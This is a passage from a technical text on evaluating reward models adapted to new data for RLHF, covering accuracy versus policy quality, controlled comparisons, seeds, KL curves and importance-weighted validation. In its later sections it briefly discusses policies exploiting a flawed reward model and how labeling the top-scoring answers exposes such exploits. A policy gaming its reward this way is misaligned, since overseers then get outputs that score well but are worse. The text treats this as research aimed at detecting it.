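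Across Lai and colleagues' reward models, accuracy correlated with policy quality at only 0.22 to 0.38, while the share of choices with both the right answer and a sound explanation correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. RRM-32B's collapse explains much of this contrast. Among the six other policies whose scores they list, the correlation is 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. Checking explanations still looks useful, but most adapted reward models output only a number, without an explanation.

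*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models recognize what a particular user wants. Across six reward models, the rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and policy quality was only 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, although the paper describes the benchmark as a robust predictor of policy quality. With six models, even a correlation of 0.8 could easily arise by chance. Ma and colleagues point out that each accuracy comes from about 1,000 pairs. More pairs make each model's accuracy more precise, but the correlation is still computed from only six models.

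### The case for label accuracy

Measuring label accuracy takes much less compute than running PPO. Malik and colleagues needed about eight minutes to evaluate a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters, while each PPO experiment took two days on 16 GPUs. With the compute for one PPO experiment, a developer could run thousands of accuracy tests, and repeating them on different prompts and languages would show where a reward model fails.

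Measuring accuracy on preference pairs is also less noisy than training a policy. A test on 1,000 pairs measures accuracy to within about 3 points, and two reward models can be compared on the same pairs. Policy training adds randomness from the sampled responses, the order of the prompts and the algorithm. The OCRM experiments had standard deviations of 2 to 3 points between runs, and earlier PPO baselines differed from better-tuned ones by much more than that.

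A policy result is also specific to one training recipe. The mismatched reward models of Malik and colleagues would score poorly in a PPO test with that policy, although they were excellent at best-of-16 selection. They might also train a different policy well. A developer who releases a reward model can't test it with every policy and algorithm, so accuracy on varied data may be the fairest general measure. For best-of-n selection, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

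These reasons support using accuracy as a first filter, since very inaccurate reward models did produce bad policies, but they support it less strongly as the final test of adaptation. Part of the problem is which answers developers use to measure accuracy. In the worked example, accuracy on the trained policy's own answers easily identified the better model, but measuring it requires training the policy first.

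### A fair test

A fair test compares policies that differ only in the adaptation method. They should all start from the same model, use the same prompts, and train on the same number of sampled responses. Every method also needs the same number of tuning runs for hyperparameters, including the learning rate and the KL coefficient.

Adaptation usually changes more than one thing, so the test needs a control that keeps everything except the supposed cause of the improvement:

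| Method | Control |
|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Retrain on the same pairs, at the same times, with equal weights |
| Domain-adversarial training | Give the same extra training with the domain loss set to zero |
| Label-shift correction | Use the same detector with its original odds |
| Augmentation | Train for the same number of steps on unedited examples |
| Pseudo-labels | Retrain for the same number of steps on the source labels alone |

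If a method also moves the KL reference or resets the value network, its control should do so too.

Each method, including the control, needs several random seeds because the differences are often small. If the standard deviation between runs is 2.5 points, three runs per method can reliably detect only differences of about 6 points. With ten runs, the threshold is a little over 2 points. The seeds should vary the training of the reward model as well as the policy, since two reward models trained on the same labels can have different exploits. *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) usefully reports both an average gain of 0.95 on an image-editing benchmark and a standard deviation of 0.06 over three policy runs.

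A second training run on the same reward provides a baseline for judging such differences. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) combines policies already trained on other rewards to predict the policy that training on a new reward would produce, then compares the prediction's error with the difference between two ordinary runs. Similarly, if an adapted policy differs from its control by no more than two control runs differ from each other, there is no evidence that adaptation helped. PoEM might also predict an adapted reward's effect with little compute, but it requires a collection of policies trained from the same starting model. It works best when the new reward is close to a combination of the preferences those policies have learned.

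Results should show true quality at several KL divergences from the initial policy, even if a method moves the KL reference during training. With only one endpoint, readers could mistake a different amount of optimization for a better reward. In the worked example, model 1's policy has a KL divergence of 1.74 nats and model 2's has 0.42. Optimizing less strongly against model 1, so that its policy's divergence is also 0.42, raises that policy's value from −0.04 to 0.51. This is still well below model 2's 0.86, so the difference in KL explains only part of the gap. A full curve would also show that the value of model 1's policy peaks at about 0.59, at a divergence of about 0.12 nats, and then falls.

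The final measurement needs new labels on the policies' outputs, from people or from a judge that had no part in training the reward models. Human judges should not know which policy wrote each response. With 500 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 2.2 points. Tang and colleagues show that sampling more responses per prompt can't replace sampling more prompts, because it leaves the error from the choice of prompts unchanged. The judges should also record serious failures, such as opening the wrong drawer, separately from average quality. Developers should choose the stopping rule before they see these labels.

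### Choosing settings without target labels

The test assumes that developers have already chosen the strength of the weights, the domain loss or another setting. Choosing these settings by accuracy on held-out source data can mislead them. In one experiment by Le and colleagues, a Qwen reward model trained on one harmlessness dataset tied for the best result on that dataset, beating its teacher by 1.48 points, but beat its teacher by only 0.52 points on another.

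Importance-weighted validation tries to correct for this. It computes the loss of each candidate on n held-out source examples and weights each example by its density ratio:

estimated target loss = (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ)

Developers then choose the candidate with the lowest estimate. With correct weights, the estimate is unbiased under the same conditions as weighted training. Validation may be useful even when weights barely affect a large network during training, because in validation they only change the measurement.

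The drawback is variance. If the average squared weight is 20, then 2,000 held-out source pairs give about as much information as 100 labeled target pairs. For an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 4.6 points. Choosing among many candidates makes this worse. If 20 settings are equally good and their measurement errors are independent, the winner will look about 9 points better than the average. Testing every candidate on the same examples helps because the candidates then share many of the errors. Flattening the weights also reduces the variance but adds bias.

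Developers can also miss errors in the weights if they use the same estimated density ratio for training and validation, because a setting that fits those errors will look good in both. Using a separately trained ratio estimator for validation helps, although the two estimators can still make similar mistakes.

When the target is a policy trained on the reward model, each candidate has its own target, because each one would produce a different policy. Developers can estimate the value of that policy before training it. They label the true value v of answers from the reference policy, then compute

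estimated policy value = Σ exp(rᵢ/β) · vᵢ / Σ exp(rᵢ/β)

In the worked example, 1,000 labeled answers would give an estimate for model 1's policy with a standard error of about 0.15, which is easily small enough to tell it from model 2's. But with 100 answers, there is a 37% chance that none are exploits. The estimate for model 1's policy would then be about 0.88, slightly higher than the true value of model 2's. Effective sample size can't reveal this failure, because the missing exploits are the answers that would have had large weights.

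A more direct check is to label the answers with the highest scores. Among 1,000 unlabeled answers from the reference policy, about ten would be exploits, and model 1 would rank them all at the top, so labeling the ten highest-scoring answers would reveal the problem. These labels can't measure average accuracy, but they are a way to reject a dangerous reward model with little labeling effort.

Random target labels are more useful for choosing between similar settings. Suppose two candidates differ by 3 points in accuracy and disagree on 10% of pairs. The standard error of the measured difference is about 3 points with 100 labeled pairs and 1 point with 1,000. A hundred labels are therefore enough to rule out a bad setting, but not to choose between good settings this close in accuracy. Unlike importance-weighted validation, random target labels require no density ratio and can reveal a change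 in the labeling rule.

A method that uses target labels to choose its settings depends on those labels, so its baseline should get them too and be free to train on them. Training on them may work better, as it did in the street-scene experiments. If developers have several labeled source datasets, they can instead hold out a whole dataset and choose the settings that transfer best to it. This gives a realistic estimate only if the source datasets differ from each other in much the same way as they differ from the target. In either case, the final comparison needs labels that developers did not use to choose the settings.
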